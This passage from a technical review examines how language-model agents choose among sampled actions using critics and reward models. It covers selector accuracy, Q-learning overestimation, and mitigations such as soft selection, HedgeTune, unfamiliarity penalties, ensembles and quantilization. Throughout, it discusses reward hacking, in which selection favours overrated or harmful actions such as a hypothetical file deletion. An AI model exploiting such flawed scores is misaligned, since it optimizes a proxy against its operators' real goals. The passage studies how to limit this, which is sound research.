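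The reference action was missing from the list in 50.3% of steps. The selector chose it in 13.6% of steps, and in 36.2% it was on the list but the selector chose something else. So when the reference action was on the list, the selector chose it only 27% of the time (13.6 out of 49.8). Choosing at random from three actions would have picked it about 33% of the time.

Biré and colleagues conclude that the proposals are the main bottleneck because missing actions account for the largest share, but their figures suggest that a better selector would help more. With the same lists, a perfect selector would take the reference action in 50% of steps. If the lists always included the reference action but the selector were no better at finding it, the agent would take it in only 27% of steps.

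The test is too narrow to settle the question. The team picked a task that this agent always fails. If the agent fails whatever it does next, the true value of every candidate is close to zero, and even an exact critic has no basis for ranking them. The selector's estimates in the published failed run fit this, starting at 0.12 to 0.14 and falling towards zero.

The reference is also a poor guide to what the agent should have done. GPT-4.1 needed only four steps, while the failed run lasted 30 and included pages where GPT-4.1 never had to act. Another route could also have worked. The matching rule compared the stated reasoning as well as the action, so a correct click with a different explanation might count as missing.

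Results from the whole benchmark better support the team's conclusion. When GPT-4.1 chose among the smallest model's candidates, the agent solved 54.3% of the tasks, no more than with the small Q-network, although GPT-4.1 solves 82.4% on its own. This suggests that the candidate lists often contained no action that was good enough. This finding does not generalize to all agents. In Kang and colleagues' terminal trial, a much stronger selector raised success by 18 points with a small proposer's candidates.

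### A critic that orders 57% of pairs correctly

Gao, Zhang and colleagues could measure the choices more directly. They used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where an agent might have to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. A four-billion-parameter model partway through training proposed actions, and its critic estimated V(s), the chance of success from a state. To compare four sampled actions, a program tried each one for one step in a copy of the game. The critic scored the resulting states, and the agent took the action that led to the highest score.

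Over 274 games, this raised success to 70.4%, compared with 54.4% for a single sampled action and 56.9% for the most common of the four. The gain over choosing the most common action is 13.5 points, with a standard error of 2.8. A control that used the copies to look one step ahead only for an action that finishes the task reached 59.5%, so most of the gain came from earlier choices.

The critic nevertheless looked weak when the team tested it on pairs of actions. They picked random states, took each candidate action, and let the agent finish the game three times from there. In 195 pairs, one action led to more successes than the other:

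| Pairs of actions | Critic's order correct |
|---|---|
| All 195 pairs | 57% |
| Half with the smaller gaps between the critic's two values | 53% |
| Quarter with the largest gaps | 71% |
| One action succeeded three times, the other never | 11 of 12 |

Most of the critic's errors do little harm because the actions hardly differ. The median gap between the values it gave the two actions was only 0.008. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two actions. In 18 of them the chances of success differ by 0.01, and in the other two by 0.30. A critic that is right on 53% of the small differences and 92% of the large ones orders 57% of all pairs correctly. Yet it achieves about two thirds of the improvement over random picks that a perfect critic would, because nearly all of that improvement comes from the two choices with large differences.

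The test also understates the critic's accuracy, because three continuations give a noisy result. If one action really succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, the worse action will be ahead in 37% of the pairs whose counts differ, so even a perfect critic would seem to be right in only 63% of those pairs.

We can therefore learn little from a selector's accuracy on pairs unless the test accounts for how much each choice matters. Bakshi and Bose's robot selectors, by contrast, were highly accurate on easy pairs but chose poorly in operation.

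### Predicting the result of an action

The 70.4% success rate is higher than a real agent could expect with this critic, because the copies reveal things the agent does not know yet. For example, opening a drawer in a copy shows whether the mug is inside before the agent decides whether to open the real drawer. When the team removed newly revealed objects from the critic's input text, the success rate fell to 59.1%.

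A fairer version replaces the copies with a world model, a language model trained to predict what the game will print after an action. With these predictions, the critic's choices raised success to 66.4%, 9.5 points above the majority vote. The same base model without this training gave 61.7%. The trained model predicted the next text exactly in 99.7% of cases where the agent had already seen everything relevant, but in only 26% of cases where the action revealed new objects. A guess about what a drawer contains can still be useful, which may be why predictions did better than text with the new objects removed.

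Selection also helped stronger proposers, but less. Three later versions that solved about 90% of the games without the critic gained two to four percentage points when the critic chose actions by their predicted results.

Accuracy was also highest for the largest gaps in ScienceWorld, a harder game about school science experiments. Late in training, the critic and world model together ranked the better action higher in 84% of the pairs with the largest gaps, but in only 55% to 58% of the other pairs. These figures count only pairs in which one action led to success and the other to failure.

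Many of the large gaps involved a choice the agent could not undo. In one task, the agent had to use the command "focus on" to name a non-living thing, then move that thing into a box. Focusing on air is allowed, but air cannot go into a box. The critics' values were 0.03 to 0.34 for focusing on air and 0.54 to 0.80 for going to the hallway. None of 24 continuations succeeded after the agent focused on air, while 19 of 24 did after it went to the hallway.

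The preference was right 95% of the time when the world model predicted that one of the two actions would end the game, but only 62% of the time when both actions let the game continue. This kind of selector is therefore much better at avoiding actions that lose the game than at judging which of two ordinary steps makes more progress.

### From one choice to a whole run

A simple identity connects the value of single choices to the success of a run. When a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, each action changes the proposer's chance of success from V(s_t) to V(s_{t+1}), and the average change is the action's advantage, A(s_t,a_t). Over a run, all the changes add up to the final result minus V(s₀), the chance at the start. Averaging over many runs of the agent with a selector gives

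success with selection − success without = average of [A(s₀,a₀) + A(s₁,a₁) + … ].

Bhandari and colleagues use the discounted-reward version of this identity, known as the performance difference lemma. The average advantage in a state is the gain from sampling minus the selection error, so selection improves the agent exactly when the gain is larger than the error, on average over the states the agent visits when using the selector. With discounted rewards, later states count less in this average.

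Good choices in some states can make up for bad ones in others, so the selector does not have to choose well in every state. But even if it chooses well in the states that the proposer usually reaches, it can make the agent worse if its choices lead to states where it chooses badly.

The identity also shows that some mistakes reduce the chance of success more than others. An action cannot lower that chance by more than V(s), so once a run is almost certain to fail, further mistakes make almost no difference. In the failed flight search, the selector's estimates started at no more than 0.14. If they were about right, all the wrong choices in that run together lowered the chance of success by at most 14 percentage points. A count of wrong steps gives the same weight to a mistake at the start and to one made when failure was already almost certain.

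Small changes in reliability can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose a task has 20 necessary steps and the proposer gets each one right 95% of the time. The table shows what happens if a selector raises this to 97% or lowers it to 93%:

| Right choices per step | Success if every mistake is fatal | Success if the agent repairs half its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 23% | 49% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% |
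| 97% | 54% | 74% |

If every mistake is fatal, raising reliability per step from 95% to 97% adds 18.5 points to the success rate of a 20-step run. In the identity, this gain is the sum of 20 average advantages of about 0.9 points each, which are hard to detect individually. Distinguishing 95% from 97% reliability at two standard errors takes nearly 800 judged choices from each agent, while distinguishing the resulting success rates of 36% and 54% takes about 60 complete runs of each. Measuring success over whole runs is therefore a sensible way to compare selectors, though it does not show where they go wrong.

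The Google Flights results are consistent with errors building up over a run. Filling in a flight search takes several correct actions, and choosing at random from the 72-billion-parameter model's lists cut success on this site from 71.6% to 24.7%, compared with a drop of only 11 points over the whole benchmark. Using the selector instead raised success on Google Flights to 77.8%.

### States and candidates unlike the training data

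A selector usually learns from runs in which something else chose the actions. When the selector chooses them, the agent reaches different states. Suppose each candidate from the proposer has a 5% chance of being a certain kind of action, and the selector always prefers that kind. With four candidates per turn, the agent takes such an action 19% of the time. A state that requires three of these actions in a row would appear in one of 8,000 training runs, but in about one of 160 runs with the selector. Even a large set of recorded runs may therefore contain almost no examples of states that the agent regularly reaches with the selector.

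Ghasemipour and colleagues distinguish this change in states from a change in actions. At run time, a selector can face both.

Biré and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar candidates by training selectors on one proposer's attempts and using them with another proposer:

| Selector's training data | Success with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Success with Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No selector | 38.8% | 69.1% |
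| Attempts by Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 71.3% |
| Attempts by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.6% | 76.6% |
| Attempts by GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | 69.5% |

Each proposer did best with a selector trained on its own attempts. With the selector trained on GPT-4.1's attempts, the smallest model gained only a quarter as much as with its own selector, although GPT-4.1 was by far the best agent. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 rarely makes the smallest model's mistakes, so its attempts contain few examples of them. An action's value also depends on the proposer. Opening a complicated form may be a good start for GPT-4.1 but a bad one for a model that cannot fill it in.

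The same problem can arise while a single proposer keeps learning. In one ScienceWorld run, Gao, Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the world model while the proposer and the critic kept training. Late in that run, the preferred action was the better one in 53% to 64% of the pairs with the largest gaps. In a matching run where they kept updating the world model, the figures were 88% and 93%.

An obvious remedy is to collect new data while the selector chooses the actions. Biré and colleagues trained a first selector on attempts that mixed preferred and random candidates, let it choose the actions in new attempts, and retrained it on all the data. They repeated this several times, and success rose until it levelled off. But the amount of data also grew, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from data that matched the agent's new behaviour.

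### The same mistake again

A selector that makes a mistake on one turn is often more likely to make another, unlike in the 20-step example, where mistakes are independent. If a command has no effect, the next state is almost the same as the last one, so a selector that overrated the command once will probably overrate it again.

Suppose that in such a state the proposer samples the same useless command half the time and a command that moves the task forward the other half. Without a selector, the agent gets out after two turns on average. If the selector always scores the useless command highest, the agent gets out only when that command is not among the candidates. This takes 16 turns on average with four candidates and 256 with eight. Adding candidates makes the loop longer because the overrated command is more likely to be among them.

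In the failed flight search, the agent got stuck in loops like this, repeatedly clicking the previous-month arrow and the return-date field without getting any further. Biré and colleagues blame the proposer, which they say offered nothing better, and describe the selector as picking the least bad option. Without the candidates' true values, we cannot tell how much the selector contributed.

A selector can avoid some loops by taking the history into account. When Bhandari and colleagues told their selectors to penalise commands that had already failed, looping became much rarer. A selector can still repeat a mistake in another form. In Bhandari and colleagues' data-merging example, the selector picked a script with the wrong labels and later approved the finished work with the same wrong labels. Khattar and colleagues' robot selector kept missing the same kind of unsafe action over many choices.

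Starting a task over does not reliably fix the selector's errors. If each attempt has an independent 36% chance of success, about 89% of tasks will be solved at least once in five attempts. But if the selector does not correctly account for a requirement of the task, all five attempts may fail in the same way.

### Training on the highest estimate

Training some selectors introduces errors in much the same way as choosing the highest-scoring action does. In Q-learning, the training target for an action is the immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. This target is too high on average because of the optimizer's curse. The network learns the inflated value, which then enters the targets for earlier states.

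Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a major cause of failures when Q-learning uses neural networks or other approximations. Suppose m actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest error is then ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, so the target is too high by

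γ·ε·(m − 1)/(m + 1).

With four actions, errors of up to 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the overestimate is about 0.06 per step. If every step has fresh errors of this size, the estimate ten steps before the end is too high by about 0.57, which is enough to make a task that will probably fail look promising.

Errors need not be random to make the highest estimate too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that when the estimates for m equally good actions have errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the highest estimate is too high by at least σ/√(m − 1).

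Inflated values change the agent's choices because some are inflated more than others. The inflation is larger when the next state has many actions with uncertain values. With errors of up to 0.1, a state with eight equally good actions looks 0.08 better than an equally valuable state with only one. A selector trained this way therefore learns to favor actions that lead to states where its value estimates are unreliable.

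van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), proposed a double estimator to remove this bias. It trains two sets of estimates, uses one to pick the best-looking action in the next state, and takes that action's value from the other. If their errors are independent, a lucky error in the first estimate does not inflate the second. The result can be too low compared with the best action's true value, because the first set sometimes picks a worse action. If it picks the best action 80% of the time and otherwise one that is worth 0.2 less, the average is 0.04 below the maximum. For an agent that will keep choosing by the first set of estimates, however, this lower figure is the correct one.

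In practice the correction is incomplete. Double DQN, a common version for neural networks, picks the action with the current network and takes its value from an older copy of the same network. The two networks share much of their error, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the bias as only partly reduced. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows in a simple model that, with approximation errors, training can settle near any of several sets of values, so removing the upward bias does not ensure that it ends at the right one. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) instead takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then the highest of those values across actions.

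### The number of candidates during training

Expected-max Q-learning, the method of Ghasemipour and colleagues, limits how far the training target can move from the proposer's own behaviour. It draws N actions from the proposer in the next state and uses the highest estimate among them:

target = reward + γ · average of max[Q(s′,a₁), …, Q(s′,a_N)].

When N is 1, the training target is the proposer's own Q. As N grows, the target moves towards that of ordinary Q-learning over the actions the proposer might write. With N above 1, the target therefore reflects the selector's own future choices.

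Sampling more actions (a larger N) also adds more error to the training target. In the import-error example, where the selector overrates installing a library, the estimate for a single draw averages 0.46, while the true value averages 0.35. With four draws, the highest estimate averages 0.69, but the true value of the actions selected averages 0.34. Going from one draw to four therefore raises the overestimation from 0.11 to 0.35, and training passes this error back to the previous turn.

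Ghasemipour and colleagues trained simulated robots from fixed sets of recordings, with the number of candidate actions, N, ranging from 5 to 400. With some sets, the robot's return rose with N, as the theory for exact values predicts. With recordings that mixed a half-trained and a fully trained controller, the return tended to fall as N rose, and other sets showed no clear pattern. The team thinks the falls may come from errors that remained in the value estimates even though it used the lowest estimate from several networks. A small N makes each update less likely to include an unusual action with a badly wrong value. Five candidates were often enough for a large gain. For one simulated runner, choosing the best of five completely random movements at each step raised the return from about 0 to 2,000.

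The quality of the proposer's unusual actions mattered as much as its average performance. Two models of the recorded behaviour performed almost equally well without a selector, but with selection, one gave much worse results and its return never rose steadily with N. Testing the models without a selector would not have revealed this difference, because a rare bad sample barely affects average performance, but the selector can choose it by overestimating its value.

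Critics trained on the outcomes of finished attempts, such as the one by Zainullina and colleagues, avoid this source of error because their training targets do not contain a maximum. They may still overrate some actions, but the agent's selection of high-scoring actions affects them only at run time. However, they estimate how well the proposer would continue without a selector, so they can undervalue an action that leads to success only if the agent chooses well afterwards.

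## Tests of selection rules meant to limit overestimation

If a selector overrates some actions, developers can train a better one, as Kang and colleagues did with a stronger model's comparisons, or keep the selector and change how the program uses its scores. Most changes of the second kind stop the program from always choosing the highest-scoring action, so they lose some benefit when that action is the best one.

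### Drawing candidates at random by score

In soft selection, the program picks candidate i with probability

pᵢ = exp(β·scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·scoreⱼ).

Many papers call 1/β the temperature. Suppose each of the four commands in the import-error example appears once among the candidates, with scores of 0.60, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.05:

| β | Read the file | Rerun the test | Install the library | Submit | Chance of success | The same with exact scores |
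|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 29% | 22% | 39% | 10% | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 27% | 13% | 58% | 2% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Best-of-N | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.70 |

With the faulty scores, the chance of success peaks at 0.38, when β is about 2.4. But the last column shows that if the scores had been exact, β = 2 would have kept only about a third of the gain from best-of-N.

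Soft selection mainly protects against large errors on a few candidates. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, show that for scores between 0 and 1, it makes no action more than

N/(1 + (N − 1)·e^(−β))

times as likely as the proposer does. For β = 2, that is 2.8 times with four candidates and never more than 7.4 times with any number.

They also derive an upper bound on regret, the shortfall in true value compared with the best possible answer. They first convert both scores and true values to percentiles among the proposer's answers. The bound is

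√ε_β·(√C_s + √C_t) + √(2 ln(1 + (C_s − 1)/N)) + ln(C_t)/β.

C_s is 1 divided by the probability that the proposer writes an answer with the highest possible score, and C_t is 1 divided by the probability that it writes an answer with the highest true value. The error ε_β equals the mean squared error when β is near 0 and approaches the largest squared error on any answer as β grows. A larger β therefore raises the first term and lowers the last. When a few errors are much larger than the rest, the bound can be lowest at a moderate β.

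This explains why softening can help, but the bound is too loose to predict how much. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the proposer produces a best answer once in 20 draws, the selector is wrong 5% of the time, and N is 256. The bound on regret is about 9.3 for best-of-N and 5.2 for the best β, although regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale.

In the experiment, a one-billion-parameter model answered prompts that probe for harmful replies, and GPT-4o scored the chosen answers for harmlessness. With a weak selector, best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft selection avoided some of the loss. But the weak selector's results ranged only from about 0.48 to 0.52 on a normalised scale, while a strong selector's ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85. The quality of the selector therefore mattered far more than the choice of β. GPT-4o's instructions also defined scores of 0 to 2 but then listed 1,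 2 and 3 as the allowed answers, which may have obscured differences as small as the weak selector's. The pessimistic algorithm of Huang and colleagues did about as well as soft selection in the same test.

On robot actions, soft selection brought modest gains in Khattar and colleagues' tests, but the best β differed between kinds of error.

### Setting the strength from known true values

The best β or N depends on how the selector errs, which cannot be determined from the scores alone. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a method called HedgeTune to calculate the best β or N from a sample of answers with both selector scores and known true values.

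For soft selection, the average true value rises with β as long as higher scores still go with higher true values among the candidates the program would pick. HedgeTune looks for the β at which this covariance reaches zero, which is about 2.4 in the import-error example. For best-of-N, let t(u) be the average true value of answers at score percentile u. HedgeTune then solves

∫₀¹ t(u)·(1 + N ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0

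for N, and rounds the result.

The method relies on a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that, as N grows, the average true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They call this result the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows a decline without guaranteeing one.

The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded true value. Suppose answers are correct if they score in the top 0.1% or between the median and the top 5%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer 45% of the time for N = 1, 76% for N = 4, 10% for N = 64 and 99% for N = 5,000, so the curve turns twice. The claim holds for best-of-N if t(u) turns at most once. Otherwise HedgeTune may stop at the wrong turning point, so it is safer to plot the whole curve from the calibration data.

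Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson sampling. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many candidates, and takes the one with the highest score. Unlike N, μ need not be a whole number, so a developer can set the average number of candidates to 1.5, for example. If the scores are percentiles, the resulting distribution of answers is

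(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)).

Best-of-Poisson closely approximates soft selection with unlimited candidates and has only one setting to choose, μ. At equal average scores, the two methods' KL divergences from the proposer differ by at most 0.007. Best-of-Poisson does not itself correct errors in the value estimate, and in the experiments the true value still rose and then fell as μ grew.

One test used 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt and a selector built to score them exactly, except for its top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true value. When these errors affected the top 5% of answers, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates.

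A more realistic test used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model supplied both the comparisons and the true values. Where the true value under best-of-N peaked and then declined, tuning found a setting near the peak. Where a selector consistently gave higher scores to responses with lower true values, the best setting was β = 0, which switches the selector off.

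HedgeTune's main requirement is calibration data with true values. For written answers, a stronger and more expensive judge can supply these values. For an agent's commands, someone would have to run the agent many times from the same state or trust a judge, and in Bakshi and Bose's robot tests the human judge made some of the same mistakes as the selector. A single tuned setting is also a compromise, because the best N can differ greatly between tasks.

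### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

A selector is probably least reliable on candidates unlike its training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate how unfamiliar each candidate is and lower its score accordingly. Their method reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for exploring unfamiliar states.

The estimate comes from a small network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations at one layer. It trains only on typical answers from the proposer, so it needs no labels. Its predictions are accurate on familiar answers and tend to be wrong on unusual ones. The program subtracts the squared prediction error, multiplied by a weight, from the selector's score and takes the candidate with the highest result. The penalty takes about as much computation as the score.

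Yu, Wu and Block trained the network on answers to GSM8K and tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the proposer and N up to 512. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Problems | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
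| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. The team highlights a 15.5% improvement, which is the relative difference between peak accuracy with the penalty and accuracy without it at N = 512. They also describe accuracy with the penalty as rising steadily with N, but their table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

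On the two harder sets, the penalty did best without the selector's score. The program then chose the answer most like a typical GSM8K answer, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from avoiding strange answers. This is supported by one of the team's examples, in which the selector's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The main results do not include a majority vote, which would have been a useful comparison because it also favors typical answers.

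When the network learned to reproduce the activations of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger versions of the network reproduced the activations more accurately but led to slightly worse choices, probably because they did so even for unusual answers.

This method cannot correct the overrating of a command that the proposer often writes. In the import-error example, the overrated installation makes up a quarter of all proposals, so it would get little or no penalty. The method can also reject a good command because the proposer rarely writes it, and finding such commands is part of the reason to sample more candidates.

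### Adjusting to the shape of the scores

The selection rule could also vary from prompt to prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the highest scores for each prompt to decide how aggressively to select. With scores between 0 and 1, their program gives each candidate the weight

(1 + (α − 1)·score/λ)^(1/(α−1))

and draws one in proportion to its weight. As α approaches 1, this becomes soft selection with β = 1/λ. At α = 2, the weight rises only linearly with the score, as in the pessimistic algorithm.

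To set α, the program takes the K highest scores and the next one down, with K about √N, and computes

κ = average over the top K of ln[(1 − score₍K+1₎)/(1 − scoreᵢ)],

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

If the top three scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 and K = 2, κ is 1.04. With κ₀ = 0.1, this gives a cautious α of 1.91. Scores of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60 give κ = 0.04 and α = 1.28, which is much closer to soft selection. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, which in their model means that many candidates score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues instead use the term for rare, enormous errors.

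The theory supports cautious selection when κ is very large and aggressive selection when κ is very small. But in the theory's model, nearly all scores are close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, so there is little to gain from any rule. The evidence for values of κ in between is experimental.

The tests covered three proposers and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with N up to 1,024. As N grew, best-of-N and ordinary soft selection tended to improve and then decline, while the linear rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided the decline and reached a higher peak than the linear rule. Its advantage depended on the models. It beat every other rule with Mistral-7B and one reward model on MATH, but only matched best-of-N with Llama-3-3B on the multiple-choice questions and the linear rule with Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K.

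The linear rule may have been easy to beat. Hsu and colleagues describe its weights as proportional to the scores, without the cut-off that lets the algorithm of Huang and colleagues give low-scoring candidates no weight. A candidate scoring 0.9 is then only 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.6, however many candidates there are.

Best-of-Tails also does not measure whether the high scores are correct. Hsu and colleagues usually set κ₀ to the median κ over all prompts, which gives half the prompts an α of at least 1.5 even when the selector is excellent. The estimate of κ is also noisy, as they acknowledge for N below 50. With eight candidates, K is 2 or 3, and the standard error of κ is more than half of κ. An agent that samples eight commands could not use the method reliably, just as it could not use the early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues.

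### Combining several selectors

Averaging several selectors reduces the errors that they do not share. If k selectors each have errors with standard deviation e, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

e²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

In the normal model with e = 3 and true values with a standard deviation of 1, choosing among eight candidates with one selector gains 0.45. Averaging five selectors raises the gain to 0.85 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.49 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging an unlimited number of selectors with that correlation would raise it only to 0.50.

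Taking the lowest of the selectors' scores is more cautious, since a bad candidate wins only if every selector overrates it. Suppose each of two selectors gives the top score to 1% of proposals, all of them bad. If their errors are independent, the chance that both overrate the same candidate among 64 is 0.6%. If both overrate the same 1% of proposals, the chance is 47%, as with a single selector.

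In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues scored answers with several reward models and used either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods led to much less overoptimization than a single reward model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, because the members often made the same mistakes. For example, reward models trained on the same data can all learn to favor long answers, in which case their agreement is not evidence that a long answer is good.

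Tests on robots gave similar results. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments, taking the lowest of several value estimates did not always prevent a decline. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, the critics' estimates differed too little for a penalty based on that difference to offset their errors.

### Picking at random from the top fraction

Quantilization means picking at random from the top fraction q of the proposer's actions, ranked by score. Jessica Taylor proposed it for agents whose goals leave out things their operators care about. The abstract in MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

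The rule limits how much selection can increase any harm, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose the program draws n candidates and picks one at random from the k with the highest scores, as in Sriraman and Block's rule, so q = k/n. Let P(a) be the probability that the proposer writes action a, and S(a) the probability that the program carries it out. Each of the n draws is a with probability P(a). Whatever the scores are, the program picks any particular draw with probability at most 1/k. Adding this up over the draws gives

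S(a) ≤ n·P(a)/k = P(a)/q.

If action a has a cost c(a) that is never negative, then

Σ S(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ P(a)·c(a).

Picking at random from the k highest-scoring of N candidates makes the expected harm at most N/k times what it would be without a selector. Best-of-N is the case k = 1, where the factor is N. If one proposal in 1,000 deletes an important file, picking at random from the top 16 of 64 candidates runs such a command at most 0.4% of the time, compared with up to 6.2% for best-of-64.

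Quantilization also keeps the highest average score of any rule with the same limit, because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. Suppose the scores are exact percentiles and no action may become more than four times as likely. With plenty of candidates, or exactly four for best-of-N, the average percentile of the chosen action is:

| Rule | Average percentile |
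|---|---|
| Random pick | 50.0 |
| Soft selection, β = 3.9 | 76.5 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3 | 77.2 |
| Best-of-4 | 80.0 |
| Linear weights with a cut-off at the median | 83.3 |
| Quantilization, q = 1/4 | 87.5 |

This order depends on measuring risk by the largest increase in any action's probability. Soft selection keeps the highest average score for a given KL divergence, and linear weights with a cut-off keep the highest average score for a given value of d, the distance used in the worst-case bounds.

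The 1/q guarantee is useful only if the proposer rarely writes harmful actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. A language-model agent uses the proposer's own distribution, which may contain many bad actions. In the import-error example, installing the library makes up a quarter of the proposals and gets the highest score. With q = 1/4 and many candidates, the agent would nearly always install the library and succeed 20% of the time. With q = 1/2, it would install the library or read the file equally often and succeed 45% of the time.

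Someone therefore has to choose q well without knowing which actions the selector overrates. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, takes the threshold as given and leaves open how an agent could adapt it. As with best-of-N, the factor, here 1/q, also multiplies over a run, so with q = 1/4 a harm that requires three particular actions in a row can become 64 times as likely.

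The same limit also applies to good actions. If the proposer writes the best command once in 100 draws, quantilization with q = 1/4 runs it at most 4% of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly predicts that limits on the strength of optimization will reduce performance too much, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere.

### What each rule needs and gives up

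HedgeTune is the only one of these methods that checks whether the selector is good, so it can keep nearly the full benefit of best-of-N when the calibration data support this. The others remain conservative even when the selector is exact, except for averaging, which then only adds computation.

| Rule | What someone must know or supply | What it gives up with a good selector | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
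| Soft selection | A suitable β | Sometimes picks lower-scoring candidates | Answers and robot actions |
| HedgeTune, best-of-Poisson | True values for a sample of candidates | Little, if the sample is representative | Answers |
| Penalty for unfamiliar candidates | Typical outputs of the proposer and a penalty weight | Good candidates that are unusual | Answers |
| Best-of-Tails | Dozens of scores per choice, λ and κ₀ | Selects cautiously on many prompts regardless of accuracy | Answers |
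| Average of several selectors | Selectors with different errors | Nothing except computation | Answers |
| Lowest of several scores | Selectors with different errors | Good candidates that one selector underrates | Answers and simulated robot actions |
| Quantilization | A suitable q and a proposer that rarely does harm | Good actions rarer than q | The 1/q proof covers both answers and actions |

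An agent that samples four commands per turn can benefit less from softer selection, because best-of-4 already makes no command more than four times as likely as in a single sample. Picking at random from the top two would halve that limit. With exact scores and normally distributed true values, it would also reduce the average gain per turn from 1.03 to 0.66 standard deviations.
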